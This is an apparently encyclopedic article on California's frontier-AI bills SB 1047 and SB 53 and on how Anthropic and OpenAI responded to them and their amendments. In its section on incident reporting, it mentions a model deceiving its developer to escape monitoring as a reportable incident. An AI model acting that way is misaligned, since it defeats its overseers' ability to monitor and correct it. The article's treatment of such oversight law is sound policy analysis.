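# Frontier AI companies' positions on California SB 1047 and SB 53

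## The two California bills and how they changed

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) and Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) are California bills on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He signed SB 53, a narrower successor, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Five companies that build such models (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI) took positions on one or both bills, some in their own letters and some through executives or trade associations. Both bills changed a great deal in the legislature, so a company that objected to SB 1047 in June 2024 was responding to a different text from the one Newsom vetoed in September.

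### Thresholds and procedure

Both bills identify the most advanced models by the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, the process that sets a model's numerical parameters. The threshold is 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion additions, multiplications and the like. A company that trains a model above this threshold, or sets out to, is a frontier developer. The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk at a tenth of that amount. In June 2024, when SB 1047 reached the State Assembly, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

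A California bill starts in the house of the legislator who writes it. Committees hear it and can require amendments before passing it to the full house for a vote. The second house repeats the process. If it changes the text, the first house votes again on whether to accept the changes. The bill then goes to the governor to sign or veto. Most signed bills take effect on the following 1 January, according to GovBuddy's bill-tracking page *SB 53*. Bills can be amended frequently during this process. The title page of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), for example, lists ten rounds of amendments between March and August.

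Companies, unions and advocacy groups register their positions on a bill by letter, and committee staff list them in their analysis. Groups can support or oppose a bill outright, or take one of two conditional positions. "Support if amended" means a group will support the bill only if its author makes stated changes, and "oppose unless amended" means it will oppose the bill until the author makes them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis dated 11 September 2025, lists Anthropic under support, and the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet under oppose unless amended. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI are not on the list, but they were not necessarily neutral, since a trade association can raise objections on a member's behalf. Staff also warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions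 after amendments printed only the week before.

### SB 1047 before August 2024

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The bill's early text required developers to be able to shut down a model until it had a "positive safety determination", in effect a finding that it lacked hazardous capabilities. Developers without one would have to certify compliance every year to a new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. Later that spring, the determination became a "limited duty exemption". The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, and the Assembly's privacy committee removed the exemption in June.

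Much of the public dispute over SB 1047 concerned the version in place from early July to mid-August. The California Legislature's text of 3 July applied to "covered models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms": mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a crime if a human did it; and other harms of comparable severity.

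Before training began, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol (SSP), a plan for preventing critical harms. The SSP had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling such a harm. The bill's only definition of "reasonable assurance" was that it did not mean full or practical certainty. The SSP had to name specific tests and the results that would count as sufficient, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. A senior officer had to certify compliance each year under penalty of perjury. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

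These duties extended to "derivatives", which included exact copies of a model and copies that someone else had fine-tuned (trained further on additional data) with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. This most affected companies that publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because the original developer had to put reasonable safeguards in place against what others might do with the copies.

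SB 1047 also required developers to be able to halt training and shut a model down promptly. Open-source programmers feared that everything they downloaded would contain a kill switch. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the duty covered only models the developer controlled. The July wording was less clear, because it applied the phrase "controlled by a developer" to derivatives but not to the covered model. Legislators added the phrase to the covered model in August.

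The Frontier Model Division, by then under the Government Operations Agency, would have received the certifications, issued guidance and charged developers fees to cover its costs. Enforcement would have fallen mainly to the Attorney General, who from 2026 could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. The Attorney General could have sought these penalties for inadequate precautions even if no one had been harmed, which lawyers and lobbyists call pre-harm enforcement. But a court could have ordered a model shut down or deleted only if it had already done harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

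### The August amendments

SB 1047 cleared its last committee on 15 August, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047*. Amendments on 19 and 22 August, several of which responded to requests from Anthropic, then rewrote its central provisions.

Amendments to SB 1047 replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says that the old standard probably demanded more of developers, but that courts have hundreds of years of precedent for the new one. The change therefore probably made the bill less strict on safety but more legally certain. The amendments also replaced certification under penalty of perjury, which some critics had said would send developers to jail for honest mistakes, with a signed statement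 of compliance. They eliminated the Frontier Model Division but kept its supervising body, the Board of Frontier Models, and expanded it from five members to nine. The Government Operations Agency took over the writing of regulations.

The amendments reversed the July enforcement rules. Under the final text, the Attorney General could seek the large penalties only for a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that created an imminent threat to public safety. The July version had set a harm condition for injunctions, and the amendments removed it. The Attorney General could therefore still go to court over a poor safety plan before any accident and ask a judge to order improvements, but could not collect the 10 percent penalty. The frequent claim that the amendments abolished lawsuits before harm is slightly too strong.

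Some changes made the bill stricter. The final text required independent audits starting in 2026 instead of 2028. The July version required a developer only to give its SSP to the Frontier Model Division, while the final text required it to publish a redacted copy and give the Attorney General the full one on request. Another change helped small companies by making a company that fine-tuned a covered model a developer in its own right only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the changes 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

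### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, returned the bill unsigned on 29 September. His main objection was that it used computing power and cost to decide which models to regulate, which he considered a poor measure of danger. He argued that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a model worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and for holding even the most basic functions of a large system to strict standards. He wanted regulation to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of where AI capabilities are heading.

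He did not make several of the usual arguments against state regulation. He did not object to the penalties, the audits or the Attorney General's power to sue, and he called for "severe consequences for bad actors". He also did not insist on leaving regulation to the federal government. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a release from his office, Wiener answered that the veto message accused his bill of both not going far enough and going too far, and that he would have welcomed this input while there was still time to amend the bill. He had a point, since concern about small, dangerous models is a reason to cover more developers, while concern about burdening basic functions is a reason to cover less of what they do. A single bill could perhaps have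 met both objections by regulating according to use or measured capability, but SB 53 did not do this either.

### The working group

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley. The group circulated a draft in March 2025 and published its final report on 17 June. It endorsed no particular bill. Its motto was "trust, but verify", and it mainly recommended that developers disclose what they know about their models' risks and how they address those risks.

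The group drew on the example of the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused cancer and concealed it. AI companies likewise know more about their own models than anyone else does, so the group wanted policymakers and outside experts to have that knowledge. It recommended that developers report serious incidents to the state and that users be able to report them voluntarily, and it emphasised independent evaluation. It noted that a company can break its own safety policy by releasing a model without breaking any law, and suggested that whistleblower protection also cover good-faith reports of such risks. The group also reported that evidence of models helping novices towards weapons of mass destruction had grown in the three months since its draft.

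The group cautioned against thresholds based on developer size because small firms can build influential and risky models. It cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. This advice is directly relevant to the design of SB 53.

### SB 53, January to September 2025

SB 53 began as a much smaller bill. Wiener introduced it on 7 January 2025 with two parts he had kept from SB 1047: protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, and CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster that would give researchers and start-ups cheap computing power. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May. The bill did not yet include the duties the companies later argued over, so the unanimous vote is not evidence of support for the eventual law.

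On 9 July Wiener announced amendments that would turn SB 53 into a transparency law for the largest developers (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would publish their safety protocols and risk assessments and report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days. A week later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed additions. Each developer would undergo an annual independent audit from 2030, which would leave time for an auditing industry to develop. Developers would also have 24 hours to notify law enforcement of incidents that posed an imminent threat. To spare start-ups, the committee limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue.

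The amendments of 5 September pulled most of this back, and critics of the law still hold them against it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes, which it said addressed the opposition's concerns:

- The audits went.
- The revenue line for the heavier duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors, who often do the outside testing of models, lost their whistleblower protection.
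- Assessments of the risk from a company's internal use of its own models became confidential summaries for the state, where the July text had made them public.
- The Attorney General lost the power to update the bill's scope by regulation, and the Department of Technology gained only the right to recommend changes to the legislature.
- The theft of a model's parameters now counted as a reportable incident only if it led to death or bodily injury.

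At least one change broadened the bill. The July text defined a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the September text lowered that threshold to more than 50. Committee staff noted that the working group had emphasised independent evaluation, which the amendments removed. The higher revenue threshold is hard to reconcile with the group's warning about developer size and with Newsom's own complaint about SB 1047. The California Legislature partly conceded this in the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), writing that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and may then need further legislation.

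The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he presented the law as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework.

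### The law as signed, and the three texts compared

SB 53 has two tiers of duties. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents, and refrain from materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework. This framework, the counterpart of SB 1047's SSP, must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, secures unreleased models against theft, and handles risks from internal use. SB 53 does not set a standard that these approaches must meet. It requires the developer to do what its framework says, whereas SB 1047 would have required reasonable care, as a court understood it. SB 53 also has no shutdown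 duty and does not ban the release of a dangerous model.

The law also allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer that meets the designated federal standards then satisfies the state's reporting duty. The provision does not apply to the framework or the transparency reports.

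The table draws on the official texts of SB 1047 as amended on 3 July 2024, SB 1047 as the legislature passed it, and SB 53 as chaptered.

| | SB 1047 before August 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost, or of covered models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, but fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, later training included; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
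| **Safety plan** | SSP before training, giving "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk; copy to the Frontier Model Division | SSP before training, to a standard of reasonable care; redacted copy public, full copy to the Attorney General on request | Large frontier developers publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it |
| **Audits** | Annual and independent, from 2028 | Annual and independent, from 2026 | None; the framework must describe the developer's approach to using third-party assessors |
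| **Incident deadline** | 72 hours, to the Frontier Model Division | 72 hours, to the Attorney General | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| **Liability** | Penalties for any breach, with or without harm; injunctions only after harm or with an imminent threat | Main penalties only after harm or with an imminent threat; injunctions without that condition | Penalties, with or without harm, for failing to publish or report, for false statements and for breaking one's own framework |
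| **Whistleblowers** | Employees, plus contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who work on models' hazardous capabilities | The same groups, with "the risk of critical harm" in place of "hazardous capabilities" | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| **Maximum penalty** | 10 percent of the cost of training compute; 30 percent for later violations | The same percentages | $1 million per violation |
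| **New agency** | Frontier Model Division, under a five-member Board of Frontier Models | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models | None to oversee developers; a temporary consortium plans CalCompute |

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, although it is usually described as the weaker bill throughout. It lets California fine a large developer before anyone has been harmed, which the August amendments had ruled out for the main penalties in SB 1047. But the offences are different. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for failing to make required disclosures, making false statements or breaking its commitments, while carelessness is an offence only if it also breaches the company's own framework.

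SB 1047's maximum fines were also much larger. The developer of a model that just met the bill's $100 million cost test could have been fined up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, and both limits would have risen with the size of the training run. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company in the upper tier. Its penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must still publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the clause provides no fine if they fail to do so.

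## Anthropic: from support if amended to endorsement

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, withheld its support from SB 1047 in July 2024, judged an amended version probably worthwhile in August, and endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. The bills changed at least as much as the company's position did. SB 53 includes nearly everything Anthropic asked for in its first letter, except the liability rule central to its proposal.

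### The July 2024 letter

On 23 July 2024, Hank Dempsey, who led Anthropic's state and local policy work, wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the last committee SB 1047 had to clear. In the letter, Anthropic (2024) took a position of support if amended. It did not support the bill as it stood and promised support only if the legislature made every change the company proposed. If the legislature made only some of the changes, Anthropic might or might not support the bill.

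Anthropic agreed with Wiener about the danger. It expected that AI systems would soon be capable of helping with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and of acting destructively on their own. It did not think companies had enough incentive to manage these risks without regulation. It therefore wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core": frontier companies should have a plan like an SSP, be honest with the public about how it works, and have a reason to make it effective. Many companies already had such plans. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which calls for stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own versions, and 16 companies had promised at a summit in Seoul that May to publish theirs.

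Anthropic proposed to rebuild the bill around three rules:

1. A company that trains a model costing more than $100 million must write and publish an SSP, but the state does not prescribe or enforce what is in it.
2. Before any harm has occurred, the state enforces only honesty. It makes sure that companies publish their SSPs and do not misrepresent whether they follow them.
3. If a catastrophe occurs, and a company's SSP fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to it, the company shares the liability, even if someone else misused the model.

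The detailed amendments allowed slightly more enforcement than this outline. They would also have let the state act against a company that failed to implement its own SSP, or where there was an imminent risk of catastrophe.

Dempsey called the liability rule the core of the proposal and defended it by comparing AI models to laptops. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, no court blames the manufacturer, which could not realistically have prevented it. An AI developer, however, can train its model to refuse. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it. Each company would state in its published SSP what it believed those steps to be, and a court could consult the SSP afterwards.

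Anthropic objected mainly to pre-harm enforcement. The July bill would have let the state sue over inadequate tests and safeguards, and Anthropic thought nobody yet knew which ones were adequate. It cited its own experience with the RSP, which was the first policy of its kind and less than a year old. The company's leaders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, had spent months drafting the policy, yet the company found many ambiguities when it first applied it to a product launch. Dempsey compared such policies to wet clay and warned that detailed rules could lock the industry into poor practices. He also pointed out that training can take months, so a developer cannot describe every later test in repeatable detail before training begins.

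This experience is better evidence against detailed rules than against outside enforcement. If a company struggled to apply its own safety policy, a new state agency would probably not write a better one. But an ambiguous policy also lets a company choose the interpretation that suits its launch date, which is a reason for someone outside the company to check. Anthropic called the RSP an effective way to manage risk based on two launches, when, by its own account, most AI systems could not yet cause a catastrophe.

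Liability after the event also has a weakness, which Anthropic did not discuss. The damage from a mass-casualty attack could far exceed what a company is able to pay, so the threat of a lawsuit is least adequate for the largest disasters. Anthropic argued that its approach should appeal to honest sceptics, who could decline, at their own peril, to guard against risks they did not believe in, but some of that peril would fall on the public.

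Anthropic also wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division, because the division would have had a broad, vague mandate and no experience building frontier models. The company feared that such an agency could harm start-ups and independent developers as well as the largest companies. Finally, it wanted to remove provisions that it thought did little to prevent catastrophes. One required uniform pricing for computing power and AI models. Another required cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, which Anthropic said duplicated federal rules.

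### The August 2024 letter

Amodei wrote to Newsom on 21 August, a week before the Assembly voted. In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "substantially improved" and "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this.

He saw most value in requiring companies to have SSPs and to tell the truth about them. Some developers still had no such plan, others had been vague, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its plan or its test results. He also approved of tying a developer's liability to the quality of its SSP, which he expected to push companies to invest in the science of reducing risk. He thought companies like his could manage the cost of compliance. He wrote that serious misuse of AI might be possible within one to three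 years.

Amodei had doubts about audits because the bill might let the Government Operations Agency use them to make its guidance on SSPs compulsory in practice. Developers would not have to follow this guidance. But the agency would also write binding rules for auditors, who had to check compliance with the whole bill, including its duty of reasonable care. Amodei did not expect the agency to use its power over auditors this way, but he thought the wording was ambiguous enough to worry about. He acknowledged that audits could work well if the state implemented them well. The July letter had not raised audits, although the bill then required them from 2028.

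Amodei was also uneasy that the Attorney General could still seek injunctions before any harm had occurred, which he called a possible route for overreach. He complained that the legislature had kept the checks on cloud customers, the short deadline for reporting incidents, and whistleblower protections that he considered too broad and open to abuse.

This letter was less than an endorsement, though newspapers and campaigners could easily take it for support. Amodei offered it to help inform Newsom's decision and did not ask him to sign the bill. If Anthropic had wanted the bill to become law, it could have said so in one sentence, as it did with SB 53. Instead, Amodei wrote about what the state should do if the bill became law, and what regulation should look like whether or not it did. In its July letter, Anthropic had committed to support the bill only if it got all its amendments, and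 by Amodei's account it had not. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark did call the bill "a promising first step", a remark that KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, recalled a year later.

In the second half of the letter, Amodei argued that AI was moving so fast that regulation was both urgent and likely to go out of date. He therefore favoured adaptable rules, and thought stricter, more detailed ones might make sense in as little as two or three years. He listed transparency as the first essential element of any law. But he warned that transparency alone would let companies announce very weak safety plans and face only the "very soft incentive" of public disapproval. He thought a law also needed harder incentives, and suggested liability for catastrophes, private regulators with a stake in preventing them, or the regulation of insurance. The last element was keeping the burden as small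 as possible, because clumsy rules could discredit the whole effort. He thought the bill's supporters had understood this too late.

### What became of the July requests

The table compares Anthropic's July 2024 requests with the Legislature's final text of SB 1047 and with SB 53 as signed. "Met" means that the text does what Anthropic asked for, whatever the reason.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
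|---|---|---|
| Leave the content of the SSP to the company | Partly met: state guidance was not binding, but the SSP had to satisfy a duty of reasonable care | Met: the framework must cover ten topics, but the law sets no standard for them |
| Before any harm, enforce only against missing or unimplemented plans, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly met: the main penalties required harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions did not | Met: fines only for missing documents or reports, false statements and breaches of the company's own framework |
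| After a catastrophe, consider the quality of the SSP in judging reasonable care | Met | Unmet: no rule on liability for catastrophes |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Partly met: the division went, but its board stayed and another agency took over some of its powers | Met: no new body to oversee developers |
| Let the Government Operations Agency raise the threshold for covered models | Partly met: the agency could move the computing threshold in either direction | Unmet: the Department of Technology can only recommend changes |
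| Drop the uniform pricing rule | Met | Met |
| Drop the checks on cloud customers | Unmet | Met |
| Protect whistleblowers only when they report false statements about the SSP or breaches of it | Unmet: protection extended to any unreasonable risk of critical harm, even where no one had broken a law | Partly met: protection covers breaches of the law and specific, substantial dangers from catastrophic risk |
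| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Unmet | Met |
| Ask for less exact and repeatable testing procedures | Partly met: developers had to record tests in repeatable detail "as and when reasonably possible" | Met: no such requirement |
| Make clear that outsiders may test a model before the required tests are complete | Met: the duties did not apply to use solely for reasonable evaluation | Met: giving evaluators access does not count as deployment |
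| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Met | Met |
| Exclude authorised military and intelligence operations, and drop the catch-all category of harm | Unmet: the catch-all stayed, and developers were exempt only where a federal contract conflicted with the bill | Met: lawful federal activity is excluded, and there is no catch-all |
| Publish a redacted SSP and keep a copy for five years, instead of filing it with the state | Partly met: the redacted copy also went to the Attorney General, who could demand the full one | Met |
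| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Partly met: $10 million, without the 10 percent alternative | Met by another test: a company appears to be covered only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations |
| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage of a few copies | Partly met: the text no longer mentioned deletion, but a court could order any relief it thought appropriate | Met: the Attorney General can seek only fines |
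| Allow 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours | Unmet | Met, except for a 24-hour deadline where there is imminent risk of death or serious injury |

By this count, SB 1047 as passed met four of the 17 requests, partly met eight and left five unmet, so Amodei's "halfway" was about right. SB 53 met 14 and partly met one. The count gives a change to the central enforcement rule the same weight as the removal of a word like "perjury", so it does not reflect how important each request was. It also does not measure Anthropic's influence. SB 53 met several requests simply because Wiener started again with a smaller bill, which he based on the recommendations of Newsom's working group.

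### The incident deadline

Anthropic asked for 15 days because, in its experience of releasing models, a 72-hour deadline was more likely to distract the people dealing with an incident than to help them. The legislature kept the 72-hour deadline in SB 1047, counted from when the developer learned of an incident or learned enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. Amodei was still objecting to the short notice in August. When Wiener expanded SB 53 the following July, the general deadline was 15 days, and it did not change after that.

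The events that trigger the reporting deadline also changed. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report anything that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm through theft of a model's parameters, a serious failure of its controls, or a model acting on its own without a user's request, even if no one had been hurt. Most of the incidents listed in SB 53 must involve death, injury or a realised catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

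Suppose a developer finds that thieves have copied a frontier model, but knows of no one harmed. SB 1047 would have required it to tell the Attorney General within three days if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 does not require it to report the theft as a critical safety incident unless someone later dies or is injured as a result. For a stolen model, this difference matters far more than SB 53's longer reporting deadline, which is 15 days instead of three.

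SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in an emergency, when it gives companies only 24 hours to report. Anthropic had not asked for this, but it fits the company's argument, since in an emergency the authorities can act on the warning.

For other incidents, the case for a 15-day deadline is weaker than Anthropic made it sound, at least under SB 53. The state's reporting form has to include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend its report later. Writing a few such sentences would hardly distract a large company for long, so the legislature could reasonably have required them within 72 hours.

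### The endorsement of SB 53

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after amendments removed the bill's audit requirement and five days before its final vote. It was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED, and large business and technology groups still opposed the bill. Anthropic (2025) would have preferred a federal law, but encouraged California to pass the bill because it expected AI to advance before Washington agreed on one.

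Anthropic's main argument was that as models became more powerful, competition might tempt developers to cut back their safety work and disclosures, and that a legal requirement would remove this temptation for all of them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft already published safety frameworks or similar documents, but voluntarily. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic already did what the bill required, and that other large companies could do the same. The endorsement therefore committed Anthropic to little new work, though it did accept fines for breaking previously voluntary promises.

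Anthropic also asked for three improvements. It worried that a threshold of 10^26 operations might miss some powerful models, and it wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards and regulators to be able to update the rules. The worry about missing models was new in 2025. In 2024 the company had asked for a power to raise the threshold, so that the law would cover fewer models as knowledge improved, and had not mentioned lowering it. The September amendments had just removed the Attorney General's power to update the bill's scope, so Anthropic's request that regulators be able to update the rules was also a criticism of the text it was endorsing.

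Liability was not among the three, and its absence is the hardest part of Anthropic's record to reconcile. In July 2024 the company had called liability the core of its proposal, and in August Amodei had warned that transparency without harder incentives could leave companies free to announce weak plans. He had suggested special liability for catastrophes, private regulators and insurance rules as remedies, and SB 53 includes none of them.

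SB 53 does have fines, which Anthropic listed among the bill's merits. They give a company a reason to keep its promises, but not to make demanding ones. For example, a developer's framework could say that it will run one brief test of whether a model helps with biological weapons and release the model unless the result is alarming. A developer that did exactly this would have complied with its framework. A court applying SB 1047 could have considered whether this was reasonable care and compared the plan with those of developers of similar models. SB 53 has no equivalent standard for the Attorney General to enforce in court. The fines may even encourage vague frameworks, because a company that promises less has fewer promises to break. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days, but only public disapproval, the soft incentive Amodei had described,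 discourages it from weakening the plan.

Anthropic's endorsement has reasonable defences. A company can support a modest bill while wanting a stronger one, and Anthropic called SB 53 a foundation to build on. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which included liability, and his working group had recommended disclosure. SB 53 also leaves other law in place, so someone injured in a catastrophe could still sue for negligence and use a company's published framework as evidence. This would preserve part of Anthropic's original idea, that an SSP shows what a company thought reasonable.

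But Anthropic did not make this argument when it endorsed the bill, or say that its earlier warning about soft incentives still applied. The endorsement is consistent with its 2024 position if seen as a compromise, but the company presented it more as a correction of SB 1047's mistakes.

Its account of those mistakes was also selective. Anthropic contrasted SB 53 with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Amodei told KQED that he had had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because the precise tests it required would have been too rigid and would soon have gone out of date. This fairly described the company's complaint in July 2024. But the bill that Newsom vetoed had since been amended, and by August Amodei had written that the amendments greatly reduced his fears for innovation and had praised the bill for leaving the details of SSPs to companies.

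### Whether Anthropic weakened SB 1047

In *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, Zeff (2024) reported for TechCrunch that the legislature had taken Anthropic's advice and that the amended bill gave the state less power over AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) described the changes as an attempt to make the bill more acceptable to the technology industry.

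The charge is largely factually correct. Anthropic asked legislators to abolish the Frontier Model Division and to stop the state from penalising inadequate precautions before harm occurred. Legislators removed the division and the main pre-harm penalties, but they refused several requests that would have weakened the bill further. They kept the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions before harm, the checks on cloud customers and the protection of contractors, and they brought the audits forward by two years. If they had accepted every request in Anthropic's letter, the state could have done little about a poor safety plan until a catastrophe was imminent or had already happened.

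Wiener disputed that he had conceded too much. In a statement quoted by Zeff, he called the amendments "very reasonable" and said they addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry. Dempsey had similarly argued in July that a narrower bill would attract wider support.

The history of SB 1047 does not support this argument very well. The Senate had passed the bill by a wide margin before the August amendments, so it did not obviously need the concessions to pass. Newsom then vetoed the amended bill. His stated reasons were that it covered only the largest models and took no account of how people used them, and none of Anthropic's main requests would have addressed these objections. The concessions did win Wiener a more favourable letter from Anthropic, but the company did not use it to ask Newsom to sign the bill.

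SB 53 is a better case for narrowing because it became law, but it too has critics. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) reported for the San Francisco Public Press that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill and that the state had traded away safety and liability provisions. In a later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised late amendments that reduced the number of people the whistleblower rules protect.

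Winshell's criticism of the whistleblower rules is relevant to Anthropic, which had asked in 2024 for contractors to lose whistleblower protection. Three days after contractors lost it in SB 53, Anthropic praised the bill's "clear whistleblower protections." It endorsed the amended bill without objecting to the change, but this does not show that it lobbied for the change in 2025. Assembly staff attributed the September amendments to the concerns of the bill's opponents, and Anthropic was not one of them.

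Nobody can know whether Newsom would have signed SB 53 with its audits intact. In July 2026, however, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that requires major frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Illinois had California's law to build on, which gives some support to the idea that a modest first law makes a stronger one easier to pass. The Illinois law also suggests that the political limits of September 2025 did not last long.

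### Audits since SB 53

California returned to audits in 2026 with two bills that Newsom signed on 9 September. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to assess AI systems. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes these audits as assessments of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. The two laws therefore mainly govern who may audit and how, and do not restore the annual audits dropped from SB 53.

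OpenAI publicly supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that a separate Californian regime could fragment the rules. Neither StateScoop nor Xinhua reported a position from Anthropic. The bills address one of Amodei's worries from 2024, that auditors without well-defined standards might lose sight of the main safety questions. AB 1405 sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, but these cover conduct and don't define what counts as a safe model.

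A dispute in Massachusetts gives a clearer view of Anthropic's position on outside assessment. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that in 2026 the three companies disagreed over a state Senate proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The split implies that Anthropic was the most favourable of the three to the proposal. If so, it was ready to accept a stricter duty than the annual audits it had worried about in SB 1047, which would fit Amodei's prediction in 2024 that firmer rules might become appropriate within two or three years. But this would not be a simple move towards stricter law. In October 2026 Anthropic promised to revise a federal bill of its own after a leaked draft angered safety advocates, who thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop,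 according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

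## OpenAI: from deferring to federal law to asking for a stronger state law

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024 because it wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models. A year later it asked Newsom to let developers satisfy California's rules by signing a federal agreement or a European code. By August 2026 it was asking California to make SB 53 stricter, though it still preferred a national law.

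### The letter against SB 1047

On 21 August 2024, the day Amodei sent Newsom his qualified approval of the amended bill, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener opposing SB 1047 and proposed no amendments (OpenAI, 2024). Kwon supported the intent behind some of the bill's provisions, above all the safe development of frontier systems, but he objected to California being the one to regulate them.

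Kwon began his case with weapons of mass destruction, because the officials who know most about them work for the federal government. He named the National Security Council, the defence and intelligence agencies, and the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Department of Commerce. He argued that they have the expertise to manage a crisis and can deal with its international side, which a state attorney general cannot. He also argued that if California hired its own specialists, it would compete with federal agencies for the same few people and leave every agency weaker.

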